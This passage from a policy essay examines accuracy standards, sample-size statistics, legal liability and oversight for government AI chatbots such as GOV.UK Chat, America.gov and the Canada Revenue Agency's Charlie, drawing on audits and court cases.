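A second standard compares the tool with what people would otherwise use, such as a helpline, a search engine or a colleague. Helpline staff are not expected to be perfect before they take calls. If the helpline is right 60% of the time and the tool 90%, withholding the tool leaves people worse informed.

Applying this standard requires error rates for human services, and auditors have measured some. *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), by the US Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA, describes unannounced visits to tax offices in which TIGTA staff asked one of three prepared questions. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) reports on a review of recorded calls. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada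 Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports on test calls to the tax agency. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called Medicare's public helpline in 2004.

Researchers have tested medical phone lines in the same way. *Emergency Department Poison Advice Telephone Calls* (Wigder, 1995) compared poison centres with hospital emergency departments. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* reports on calls about seven invented cases.

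| Service | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US tax offices | 61 visits where staff gave full assistance | 54% right |
| US tax phone lines | 200 recorded calls | 93% free of inaccurate information |
| Canadian tax agency, personal tax | Test calls | 17% right |
| Canadian tax agency, business tax | Test calls | 54% right |
| Canadian tax agency, benefits | Test calls | 56% right |
| Medicare's public helpline | 420 test calls | 61% right, 29% wrong, 10% unanswered |
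| Illinois emergency departments, on poisoning | 156 test calls | 64% right |
| Poison centres | 18 test calls | 94% right |
| Dutch out-of-hours medical lines | 357 test calls | 58% given the right urgency, 41% too low |

Most of these results are far below 90%, but they don't show that GOV.UK Chat would beat the services. Testers choose their questions, and one hard question can dominate the result. At the US tax offices, 20 of the 28 wrong answers concerned a spouse's share of a joint refund. TIGTA also warns that its sample does not support an estimate for all visits. Reviews of medical phone lines show a similar effect. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) reports that studies with simulated patients found inadequate advice more often than studies with real patients.

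Measured accuracy also depends on who marks the answers. In Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the agency put its own accuracy at 92%, while auditors measured 17% in test calls about personal tax. Much of the gap comes from the type of question. About 80% of real calls concern the caller's own account, and when the auditors listened to recorded calls about personal tax, they judged 93% of the answers to such questions accurate. They judged 50% of the answers to general questions accurate, though that figure probably rests on about ten calls. The agency's marking was also lenient. One of its evaluators passed a call after checking a single answer, although the others were wrong.

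Medicare's figures conflict in the same way. A 2006 White House statement, archived online by the American Presidency Project, cites internal monitoring that put the helpline at 93%. GAO asked Medicare's call centres for doctors and other providers four policy questions, 75 times each, and judged only 4% of the answers both correct and complete.

A poor comparison can make almost any tool look good or bad. Canadian auditors put six questions to Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, and it got two right. The radio station CJME reported that Karen Hogan, the auditor general, called this "a little more accurate" than asking an agent about personal taxes. But only two of the six questions were about personal tax. The other four covered business tax and benefits, where agents did much better, and the agents' average across the three areas was 42%, above Charlie's 33%. Six questions are too few to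 show which was better, since Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Other public AI tools got five of the six right, which is more encouraging but almost as uncertain.

A fair test would put several hundred real questions from recorded calls to both the tool and helpline staff, and have experts mark the answers without knowing whether the tool or staff gave them. The IRS, the US tax agency, has both chatbots and recorded calls, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the agency's data on chatbot performance is unreliable (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*).

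The main objection to the comparative standard is that it sets a lower bar for agencies with worse helplines. If staff are right 17% of the time, a chatbot that is right 33% of the time passes. Experts quoted in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) called it risky for the Canada Revenue Agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate answers.

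Comparing the tool with the best service the agency could reasonably offer can meet this objection. On poisoning, a tool that is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than the Illinois emergency departments but less accurate than the poison centres. The poison centres were clearly a realistic alternative, since emergency staff told 48% of callers to ring one. The IRS requires its office staff to work through a question-by-question tax tool, which some skipped, so the fair comparison there is with staff who use it.

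### Whether an average gain is enough

If 10,000 people switch from a helpline that is right 80% of the time to a tool that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 of them still get a wrong answer. If the two make their mistakes independently, the switch harms 800 of those 1,000, who would have got the right answer from the helpline, and helps 1,800 other people, who would have got a wrong one.

The case for switching is that nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Each person's risk of a wrong answer falls from 20% to 10%, so each would choose the tool. This is a good argument when the risk does fall for everyone.

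The case for switching from the helpline to the tool fails when the new errors fall on a particular group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people have unusual circumstances, such as several sources of income. The helpline is right 80% of the time for everyone, while the tool is right 45% of the time for this group and 95% of the time for the other 9,000. The tool is still right 90% of the time on average, but it gives people with unusual circumstances more wrong answers than right ones, so they would not choose to switch.

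If a tool gives better answers on average, that can justify new errors as long as they are no more serious than the old ones and no identifiable group does much worse. An agency can check how groups fare by scoring the tool's answers separately for each one, for example people in Scotland or people who write vague questions. If one group does worse, the agency could keep its helpline open and have the tool send those people there. Closing the helpline to pay for the tool would remove that option.

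### Limits that tighten with severity

The comparative standard treats every error alike unless the agency weights them. A third standard sets a separate limit for each kind of topic, stricter where a mistake can do more harm. An agency could accept 1 wrong answer in 50 about clinic hours but only 1 in 1,000 about who should not have a vaccine. If the vaccine error does 20 times as much harm, the expected harm per answer is the same for both topics. Setting limits by topic also directs scarce expert time to where it is most useful.

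The weakness is that someone has to judge severity in advance, and small losses can add up. A rule based only on the harm to each person would put errors about the maternity grant in a lenient class, although a repeated error could cost families a great deal in total. A question about opening hours may also come from someone who needs an emergency pharmacy that night.

The agency can reduce both problems by multiplying the harm of an error by the number of people likely to receive it, and by putting a question in the stricter class when its class is in doubt. Some judgements will still be wrong, but setting a single limit for all topics also involves a judgement, namely that every error matters equally.

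### No generated text on the gravest topics

For poisoning, overdose and similar emergencies, even 1 error in 1,000 may be too many. A fourth standard bans generated text on these topics and allows only links, quoted passages or advice that experts wrote beforehand, so the model cannot invent a dose. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, gives a reason for such a rule in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*. He says AI assistants can explain what a substance is, but "they can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product.

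The objection to giving people only quotations or links is that they still need an answer. A quotation can omit the sentence that matters, and a frightened parent who gets only a link may do something unnecessary or dangerous. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a review of 348 young children whose families took them to New Jersey emergency departments without calling poison control first. About 65% of the children could probably have stayed at home.

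A tool can give specific advice without generating any text. *webPOISONCONTROL* (Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske, 2016) describes an American web tool that asks for the substance, the amount, and the person's age and weight, then applies one of more than 1,200 sets of rules that toxicologists wrote. Across 9,256 cases, it recommended staying at home in 73.3%, going to an emergency department in 2.1% and calling poison control in 24.5%. A toxicologist reviewed every case and found no mistakes in the calculations.

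The tool achieves this by accepting only simple cases, in which the person has swallowed one substance, has no symptoms or serious illness, and is not pregnant or suicidal. A general health chatbot would also need to recognise an emergency from a message like "she's eaten something from under the sink". Banning generated text therefore moves some of the risk to the step that sorts the questions.

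### What a clean test can prove

Litovitz and colleagues had follow-up reports on 2,118 of the people whom the tool told to stay at home, and none had suffered a major effect. That does not put the risk at zero. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%. For small p, the solution is close to:

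p = 3/n

With 2,118 clean cases, the rate is below about 0.14%, or 1 in 700, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the people who reported back resemble the 69% who did not. A parent whose child was hospitalized may have been less likely to fill in the form.

The same rule gives the sample an agency needs:

| To show that serious errors are rarer than | Answers to mark, with no serious error |
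| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

If the markers find one serious error, they need about 4,700 answers in all to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they find two, they need about 6,300. A tool has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without a serious error.

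The calculation assumes that the markers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, finding none in 3,000 answers shows a rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. This is a serious problem for automated marking, since the model that graded answers for Feldman and colleagues missed most factual errors. A raw score on PubHealthBench also cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000, because about 5.5% of its questions are ambiguous or invalid.

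The sample must also reflect the questions people ask on each topic. If 2% of 3,000 marked answers concern medicines, and all 60 of them are free of errors, this shows only that the error rate on medicines is below 5%.

Government Digital Service staff scored 1,084 answers by hand from GOV.UK Chat's web pilot. Even if none had contained a serious error, the true rate could have been nearly 0.3%, or about 63 of the 22,880 answers in the illustration above. The tool has also changed models since then, so the result would no longer apply.

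A change of model or corpus can alter any answer. When Canadian auditors tested Charlie in 2025, it followed fixed rules. By early November the Canada Revenue Agency planned to expand the chatbot's content from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), and that month it switched Charlie to generative AI. The new version scored close to 90% before release, but its accuracy in real use was still unverified, Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* reports. Checking it would take little work. TIGTA planned its sample of 200 recordings, from nearly 3.8 million calls, to be accurate to within six percentage points. A random sample of 400 live chatbot answers would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three points.

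### Limits that agencies have set

Numerical limits on errors seem to be very rare. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) mentions an "accuracy threshold" of 70% for Charlie but describes it as a measured result, so it may not have been a required minimum. The Government Digital Service has published GOV.UK Chat's score of 90% but not the score it would have needed for release.

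TIGTA's sampling plan assumes a 10% error rate to calculate the sample size, not because the watchdog considers that rate acceptable. No agency or research group appears to have published a maximum acceptable rate of serious errors for a tool that answers from official guidance.

Agencies set numerical targets for speed. The Canadian tax agency aimed to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes. Call times and keeping to schedule counted for 45% of the score in its agents' performance reviews, while the accuracy and completeness of their answers counted for 9%.

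### A worked example

The following example standard, for a fictional health agency, combines the four approaches and sets separate limits for false, unsupported and incomplete answers. The limits are invented, and a real agency would need to justify its own. An answer counts as unsupported only if it adds something that nothing in the corpus supports, and as incomplete only if it omits something that would change what the reader should do.

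| Topic class | Examples | False | Unsupported | Incomplete | Answers to mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical | Clinic hours, ordering a leaflet | 2% (1) | 5% (8) | 10% (20) | 300 |
| Routine advice | Time off school, vaccination schedule | 0.5% (1) | 2% (12) | 5% (38) | 1,000 |
| High risk | Who should not have a vaccine, medicines in pregnancy | 0.1% (0) | 0.5% (8) | 1% (20) | 3,000 |
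| Emergency | Poisoning, overdose | No generated text | No generated text | No generated text | See below |

The percentages are the limits, and the numbers in brackets are the most errors the markers can find while still leaving the agency 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. For example, a tool giving routine advice passes with one false answer in 1,000, because the true rate is then probably below 0.47%, but fails with two, because the rate could be as high as 0.63%.

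The agency tests whether the tool recognises questions about emergencies. Staff write 3,000 messages in the words that worried people use, and the tool must respond to every one with the emergency number and the official passage. Passing this test shows that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such messages.

In the other three classes, the tool must also do at least as well as the agency's helpline on the same questions. One expert would need about 360 hours to mark the 4,300 answers at five minutes each. That time is not trivial, but it is modest for a tool that may answer hundreds of thousands of questions.

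After release, the agency checks 1,000 live answers on routine advice each month. If more than five are false, the tool stops generating answers in that class and shows links instead until the agency has fixed the cause and repeated the test. A tool that gives false answers 0.1% of the time would trigger this by chance less than once in 1,000 months, while one that gives them 1% of the time would trigger it in 93% of months.

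If the tool gives one confirmed false answer on a high-risk topic, it switches to quoted passages on that topic the same day, because more people could be harmed while staff wait for a clear statistical pattern. Staff repeat the full set of tests when the model or its instructions change. When a single page changes, they retest only the questions that depend on it.

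## Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found that GOV.UK Chat wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would arise when someone gives a house to a sister. A person who acts on that answer may still owe the tax, and the group tells readers that they remain responsible for following the tax rules and could face penalties for mistakes. But the agency that runs the tool, the company that supplies the model and any contractor that built the system all helped to produce the answer. With a staff tool such as Elsa, an official may also have passed the answer on.

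### Explaining, correcting and paying

Accountability can mean having to explain an error, correct it, or pay for the harm it caused. A party can have one of these duties without the others. New York City, for instance, acknowledged the problems with its chatbot but left it running.

| | Explain the error | Correct it | Pay for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Controls the corpus and instructions, so it can explain most errors if it kept logs | Can change a page, a filter or the whole tool | Rarely in the US, sometimes in the UK |
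| Model supplier | Can describe the model's general weaknesses, but seldom why it gave one answer | Can release a better model | Depends mainly on its contract with the agency |
| Contractor | Can explain design choices, such as how it cut up the documents | Can repair the tool while its contract lasts | Depends mainly on its contract with the agency |
| Staff member | Can say what they checked | Can withdraw a letter or ask for a decision to be reopened | Almost never personally in the US |

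For GOV.UK Chat, it is fairly clear who has to explain an error. Government Digital Service names its Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner and describes Anthropic, the model supplier, as providing advice and engineering support. Responsibility for America.gov is more spread out, because one body runs it, another built it and two companies supply the models. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports the site's promise that the accuracy of its answers is "never influenced by third parties". The promise may refer to advertisers or lobbyists, but it can't be literally true of Google and Elon Musk's company, whose models write the answers.

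FDA staff are responsible for the last check on answers from Elsa, the agency's AI tool. BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* reports that the consulting firm Deloitte was developing Elsa and that the agency expected human reviewers to verify its citations. The *Rules of Behavior* for USAi, a shared AI service for federal agencies, tell each user that they are "responsible for all actions performed using your account." Blaming staff for a wrong answer is fair if they have the time and sources to check it, but not if managers expect a review in minutes, because staff have the least control over the tool.

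A reviewer who misses an error may be disciplined but is unlikely to be sued, because a 1988 federal law shields employees from personal liability for ordinary negligence at work. Contractors do not get this protection automatically, though they can sometimes share the government's immunity if they followed its instructions. A user who lost only money would have to show that a company they had never dealt with owed them a duty of care.

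Correcting a wrong answer and compensating for it both depend on an explanation of how it was produced. A drug company that challenges an FDA decision in court relies on the administrative record, the file of material behind the decision. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if AI contributed to a decision, it might be impossible to know how the agency reached it. Good logs of the tool's answers would solve part of this problem.

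### Why Americans misled by official advice often get nothing

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy personnel staff how much extra he could earn without losing the pension. They gave him an old rule, under which he would lose it only if he earned too much two years in a row. Congress had since changed the rule so that one year over the limit was enough. Richmond took the extra work, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the pension scheme, withheld six months of payments, worth $3,993.

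In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1990) rejected Richmond's argument for *estoppel*, a rule that prevents someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only what Congress has authorised. Congress had not authorised a pension for someone who earned as much as Richmond, and an official's mistake could not change the statute.

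In the argument recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Charles Richmond*, the government's lawyer acknowledged that part of the bad advice came from an outdated official form. A chatbot could make the same mistake by retrieving an old page, and its user would have the same problem in court.

In a later claim, OPM applied the rule to a man who had accepted a job because two senior officials promised him a waiver of a pay restriction. The officials had no authority to make the promise, so he got nothing. It is hard to see how a chatbot's answer could bind the government when the officials' promise did not.

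Suing for negligence is also difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for many wrongs by its employees, but it excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so a family that had overpaid for a house after a faulty federal appraisal could not recover the difference. The exception mainly concerns financial loss, so a parent whose child fell ill after a wrong vaccine answer might have a better chance. The parent would still have to prove that the answer caused the illness and overcome the Act's other exceptions, including one for policy choices.

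Under the FDA's rules, guidance documents bind neither the public nor the agency, although staff may depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement. An employee's informal advice, spoken or written, represents that person's best judgement at the time and does not commit the FDA. A company that wants a commitment can ask for a formal advisory opinion, which the agency must follow until it changes or withdraws the opinion. An answer from Elsa or America.gov does not go through that process.

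The U.S. Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel* states that the general rule holds even when it causes hardship in particular cases. In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court gave the practical reason that if the government had to honour every mistaken statement, agencies would give out less information, and people who could not afford private advice would suffer most. This argument is serious, but it protects the supply of advice by making the people who receive bad advice bear the resulting losses.

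People are more likely to succeed when defending themselves against a punishment than when claiming money. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict people for doing what its officials had told them they could do. Federal tax law also cancels penalties, but not the tax itself, when wrong written advice from an IRS employee caused them and the taxpayer asked in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. Chatbot users may not qualify for this relief, because a chatbot is not an IRS employee.

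### A company held to its chatbot's answer

The best-known decision on a chatbot's wrong answer held the company responsible, but it involved an airline. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already flown. Moffatt booked two flights and applied on time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

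The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) found negligent misrepresentation. Under that test, the airline had to owe Moffatt a duty of care and to have carelessly made a misleading statement. Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (Two slips in its arithmetic seem to have left the award C$20 short.)

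Air Canada appeared to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Another of Air Canada's arguments matters more for official tools. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, but GOV.UK Chat and America.gov both tell users to do roughly that.

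Even so, the decision would be weak support for someone suing an agency. The duty of care rested on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, which a person asking about vaccines does not have with a health department. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing a copy, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have worked. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) calls the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

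The Moffatt ruling is not really about generative AI either. The airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have given scripted replies. Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

No court seems to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether an agency is bound by an answer from its own chatbot. The nearest recent case may be *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued over ChatGPT output that a journalist had received and that falsely described the host as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had received warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the accusation. But that was a defamation claim by a third party, and a user who believed an official answer would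 be in a different position.

### Legitimate expectation in the UK

British courts can sometimes hold a public body to what it said, under a doctrine called *legitimate expectation*. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman and a few other patients that they could live in a particular home for life. When the authority later decided to close the home, the Court of Appeal held it to the promise.

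Someone who wants a court to enforce an answer has to meet several conditions:

- The statement was clear, unambiguous and without any relevant qualification.
- The person had disclosed all the relevant facts.
- The body had the legal power to do what it said.
- Going back on the statement would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. It helps if the person relied on the statement and lost out.

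Published guidance can meet these conditions, but it rarely does. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers relied on a tax authority booklet about when someone stops being a UK resident. The Supreme Court accepted that such a booklet could in principle bind the authority, but it read the booklet as a whole and found that it did not contain the promise the taxpayers claimed.

GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about the house was clear, but its user would probably still lose a case based on it. The app's terms qualify every answer, a one-line question leaves out facts that could change the tax due, and HMRC has only limited discretion not to collect tax that the law imposes. A case based on the winter fuel answer would be even weaker, because that answer included a suggestion to check the income threshold.

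A claimant must normally also go to court within three months and risk paying the other side's costs, which makes the doctrine more useful to companies than to most chatbot users. A complaint to an ombudsman is free and can lead to a recommendation of compensation, but the government can refuse to pay, as it did in December 2024 over poor communication about changes to women's state pension age.

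### Simple answers to unsettled law

A user can bear a loss even when an answer is not plainly wrong. In *Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) point out that many agencies must explain the law as well as enforce it. They argue that official explanations often present complicated or disputed law as if it were simple, which they call "simplexity". An agency can do this by stating its own reading of a disputed rule as settled law, or by leaving out an exception.

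Suppose courts disagree about whether a certain expense is deductible, and the tax agency's tool answers "No". A taxpayer with an accountant learns about the dispute and may claim the deduction, while one who relies on the tool pays more tax and probably never finds out. If the tool had wrongly answered "Yes", the agency could later demand the tax. The user bears the risk either way, and that risk is greatest for people who cannot afford an adviser.

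People need simple answers. Most have ordinary circumstances, and a reply that covered every exception would be as hard to use as the statute. But a tool can give a simple answer and still add, in one sentence, that the law is disputed or that the answer assumes the user has no other income. The stronger part of the argument concerns who bears the loss when a simplified answer is wrong.

Blank and Osofsky studied federal tools from 2019 to 2023, partly for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to how government works. The result was Recommendation 2022-3, published as ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). Among its twenty points, it asks agencies to:

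- be open about a tool's limits where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts
- correct errors promptly and keep a public, searchable archive that explains each update
- offer a human contact when the tool cannot answer
- give users a written record of the conversation, with the date and time
- consider whether relying on an answer in good faith should protect users from penalties
- announce prominently, including in the written record, if the agency may depart from an answer.

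ACUS warns that people who enter details of their own circumstances may assume the reply accounts for every detail. America.gov encourages this assumption. Scribner quotes the site as promising that the more specific a question is, "the better we answer, right down to your dates, state, and circumstances".

America.gov meets some of the recommendations. It links to its sources, and the order that set it up keeps phone, mail and walk-in services open, according to Kniep (2026), in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do*. But when its answers on political topics changed on launch day, the government did not publish the kind of explanation ACUS describes.

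The recommendation is weakest on reliance. Agencies need only "consider" protecting users, so an agency could prominently announce that nobody can rely on its tool and still comply in full. ACUS has since returned to the subject in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), which covers how far people can rely on the interpretations in guidance given to individuals.

### When nobody wrote the answer

ACUS adopted its recommendation five months before ChatGPT's release, when most official chatbots chose from answers that staff had written and approved. Nobody approves the wording of a generated answer before the user reads it, though an official may have approved the source page and the instructions.

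| | Scripted answer | Generated answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approved the wording | The staff who wrote it | Nobody |
| What an agency can publish in advance | Every question and answer | The sources, the instructions and test results |
| How a user proves what it said | By looking up the script | With a log or a screenshot |
| What carelessness looks like | Approving a false sentence | Poor testing, or ignoring known errors |

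Some of the ACUS recommendations are hard to apply to generative tools. ACUS asks agencies to publish all the programmed questions and answers, but no complete list exists for a generative tool. It also asks agencies to explain how the learning works in tools that "learn to provide different answers" over time. A typical language model does not learn from each user, yet its answers still vary. A better rule would require the agency to publish what it can control and to record the answers as the tool gives them.

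*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that they can clear a chat to make later answers more accurate, but that they will then lose access to their earlier questions and answers. A user who follows this advice could delete their only evidence of a wrong answer. The service could easily prevent this by offering a dated copy of the chat before deleting it.

An agency should not get an extra excuse for a wrong answer because the text was generated. It chose a system whose output it could not fully check in advance, and it can test and monitor that system. The reasoning in *Moffatt* supports this view, since the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, not who had written the words.

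### What a disclaimer can do

DSIT's October 2025 terms for GOV.UK Chat warn that AI tools make mistakes and state: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." Users must also accept the terms for the whole app, set out in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*. Those terms offer the content "as is", with no guarantee that it is current, accurate or complete. They exclude the provider's liability for most losses, including those from negligence, but not for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

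The same terms state, "We do not publish advice on the GOV.UK app", and tell users to get professional or specialist advice before acting on its content. Taken literally, that would mean consulting a professional before keeping a child with measles at home for 4 days.

The government's public statements, including its promise of reliable answers, sound different. Government Digital Service (2026) launched the tool as "rooted in the principles of clarity, accuracy and trust". America.gov also mixes confidence with caution. When Scribner asked one of the site's suggested questions, about investing for a child, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice and then described what families usually do.

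There is a good case for disclaimers, because the tools make mistakes and hiding this would be worse. A warning can prompt someone to open a link before making an expensive decision. Canada's trial chatbot, AI Answers, displays a disclaimer at the top of the page saying that its answers are for information only and are not official advice (Government of Canada, 2025). This is more useful than a sentence in terms of use that few people read.

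The argument against disclaimers is that a service should not encourage people to rely on its answers and then deny responsibility for them. The government built GOV.UK Chat partly to reduce calls to its helplines, which works only if people act on the answers without calling. Some early users also believed that they would notice any mistake, which is unlikely if the answer omits a condition stated on a page it does not link to.

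A warning about an answer's limits is different from a refusal of liability. A warning such as "This answer assumes that your pension is your only income" helps the user decide what to do, while "You are responsible for checking" mostly shifts the loss to the user without indicating what might be wrong. An agency can keep the useful warning and still accept some responsibility for errors that a reasonable user would miss.

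Take-it-or-leave-it terms are also weak evidence that users have accepted the risk. The Office of Data and Innovation's *Conditions of use* (2026) for AskCA, California's prototype assistant, tells anyone who disagrees with the conditions to leave and says they can change without notice. People who need an answer from the state cannot choose another state government with better terms.

British courts do not always accept a disclaimer. In *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), a council valued a house for a mortgage and disclaimed responsibility for the valuation. The buyers relied on the valuation, and the house turned out to have serious defects. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because buyers of modest homes commonly relied on such valuations and could not easily afford another. The comparison with GOV.UK Chat is imperfect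 because the buyers had paid for the valuation, whereas GOV.UK Chat is free. Consumer law now also requires such disclaimers to be fair, and it covers government departments. No court has tested whether GOV.UK Chat's terms meet that requirement.

### Asking a US agency to correct its information

Americans who cannot get compensation may still be able to ask for a correction. The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to have guidelines on the quality of the information they publish and a procedure for correcting it. An affected person files a request that identifies the information, explains why it does not meet the guidelines and proposes a correction. Under White House instructions from 2019, the agency should normally reply within 120 days, and the person can appeal within the agency.

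The Act clearly applies to many guidance pages. For example, someone who objected to the CDC's page on autism could request a correction, citing the large studies that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. If the request succeeded, the correction would reach every tool that uses the page, which a chatbot's developers could not achieve.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a chatbot's answer. The White House guidelines define "dissemination" as distribution to the public and exclude correspondence with individuals. An agency could argue that each reply is correspondence with one person. But a public tool looks more like a publisher when it can give the same reply to thousands of people and stores some answers for reuse, as America.gov does. The Act does not cover Elsa's answers as long as they are shared only among staff.

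The Act's biggest weakness is that the agency judges its own work. When the salt industry challenged federal statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. A 120-day wait is also too long during an outbreak or before a tax deadline. For most wrong chatbot answers, a "report an error" button with a public reply within a few days would do more good.

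### Protecting people who relied on an answer

The most modest reform would turn ACUS's suggestion about penalties into a rule. Someone who gave accurate facts, received a clear answer from an official tool and acted on it in good faith would owe the tax but no penalty, and perhaps no interest. The agency would give up little, since penalties are meant to punish carelessness and trusting an official answer is seldom careless. The IRS already does something similar for written advice from its employees.

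People who miss a benefit because of a wrong answer need the agency to accept a late claim. If a chatbot wrongly tells an eligible mother that she cannot get a maternity grant, and she learns the truth after the deadline, cancelling a penalty does not help her. In the US, *Richmond* does not prevent agencies from accepting late claims if Congress authorises the payment, because the ruling limits what courts and officials can promise without a statute.

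Compensation could be affordable if serious errors are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool gives a million answers a year about tax and benefits, and 1 in 500 leads someone to lose £400. The total loss is £800,000, or 80p per answer. Without compensation, 2,000 people lose £400 each. If the agency pays, all taxpayers share the cost, and the agency gains a financial reason to fix its most expensive errors. An agency could estimate its own figures by checking a sample of live answers for errors.

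A compensation scheme would also attract abuse. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong in the user's favour, someone who rephrases the question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one such answer. They could then save that reply and ignore the rest. A fair scheme would therefore base decisions on the whole conversation and require the user to have disclosed the important facts, much as British courts do when someone claims a legitimate expectation.

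The fear in *Richmond* that agencies would stop giving advice is a good reason to begin by waiving penalties and accepting late claims, which costs less than full compensation. An agency could also limit protection to topics where its tool has passed a strict test. Each protected answer would include a plain statement of what the user can rely on.

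## Oversight before and after release

Waiving penalties and accepting late claims help people only after a wrong answer has harmed them. Oversight should catch the error sooner. Every measure misses some failures, so an agency needs several that act at different times.

| When | Measure | A failure it can catch | A failure it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Impact assessment | A benefits tool with no route to a human adviser | A wrong figure in one answer |
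| Before release | Expert marking | A false answer on capital gains tax | An answer that goes wrong when a page changes |
| Before release | Adversarial testing | A trick that makes the tool write something harmful | An honest question in vague words |
| Before release | Staged pilot | Real users leaving out key facts | Errors affecting people who did not volunteer |
| During use | Human review | An invented source that will not open | A plausible answer with a condition missing |
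| During use | Monitoring | A sudden rise in refusals | A steady error on a rare topic |
| During use | User reports | A mistake the reader recognises | A benefit the reader never learns about |
| Afterwards | Incident reporting | The same fault at two agencies | Harm that nobody connects with the tool |
| Afterwards | Independent audit | A fault the agency overlooked or played down | Changes made after the audit |
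| Afterwards | Withdrawal | Further copies of a known error | Losses of people who have already acted |

Random checks are slow to find errors that affect few questions. Suppose a revised page makes one answer wrong, and 50 of a tool's 10,000 weekly questions get that answer. Staff who mark 100 random answers a week have a 39% chance of seeing the error in the first week. They need about six weeks to reach 95%, and by then 300 people have received the wrong answer. Staff who rerun a page's test questions whenever the page changes could find the error the same day, but only if someone has written a question that exposes it.

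Finding an error achieves little if nobody has to act on it. New York City left its business chatbot running after reporters showed that it advised people to break the law. An agency can avoid this by deciding before release which results will require it to take the tool offline.

### What US policy requires

The main federal policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal or other important consequences for any of several listed interests, such as civil rights, access to government services, and human health and safety.

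For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real use
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and look for harm
- train the people who operate the tool
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

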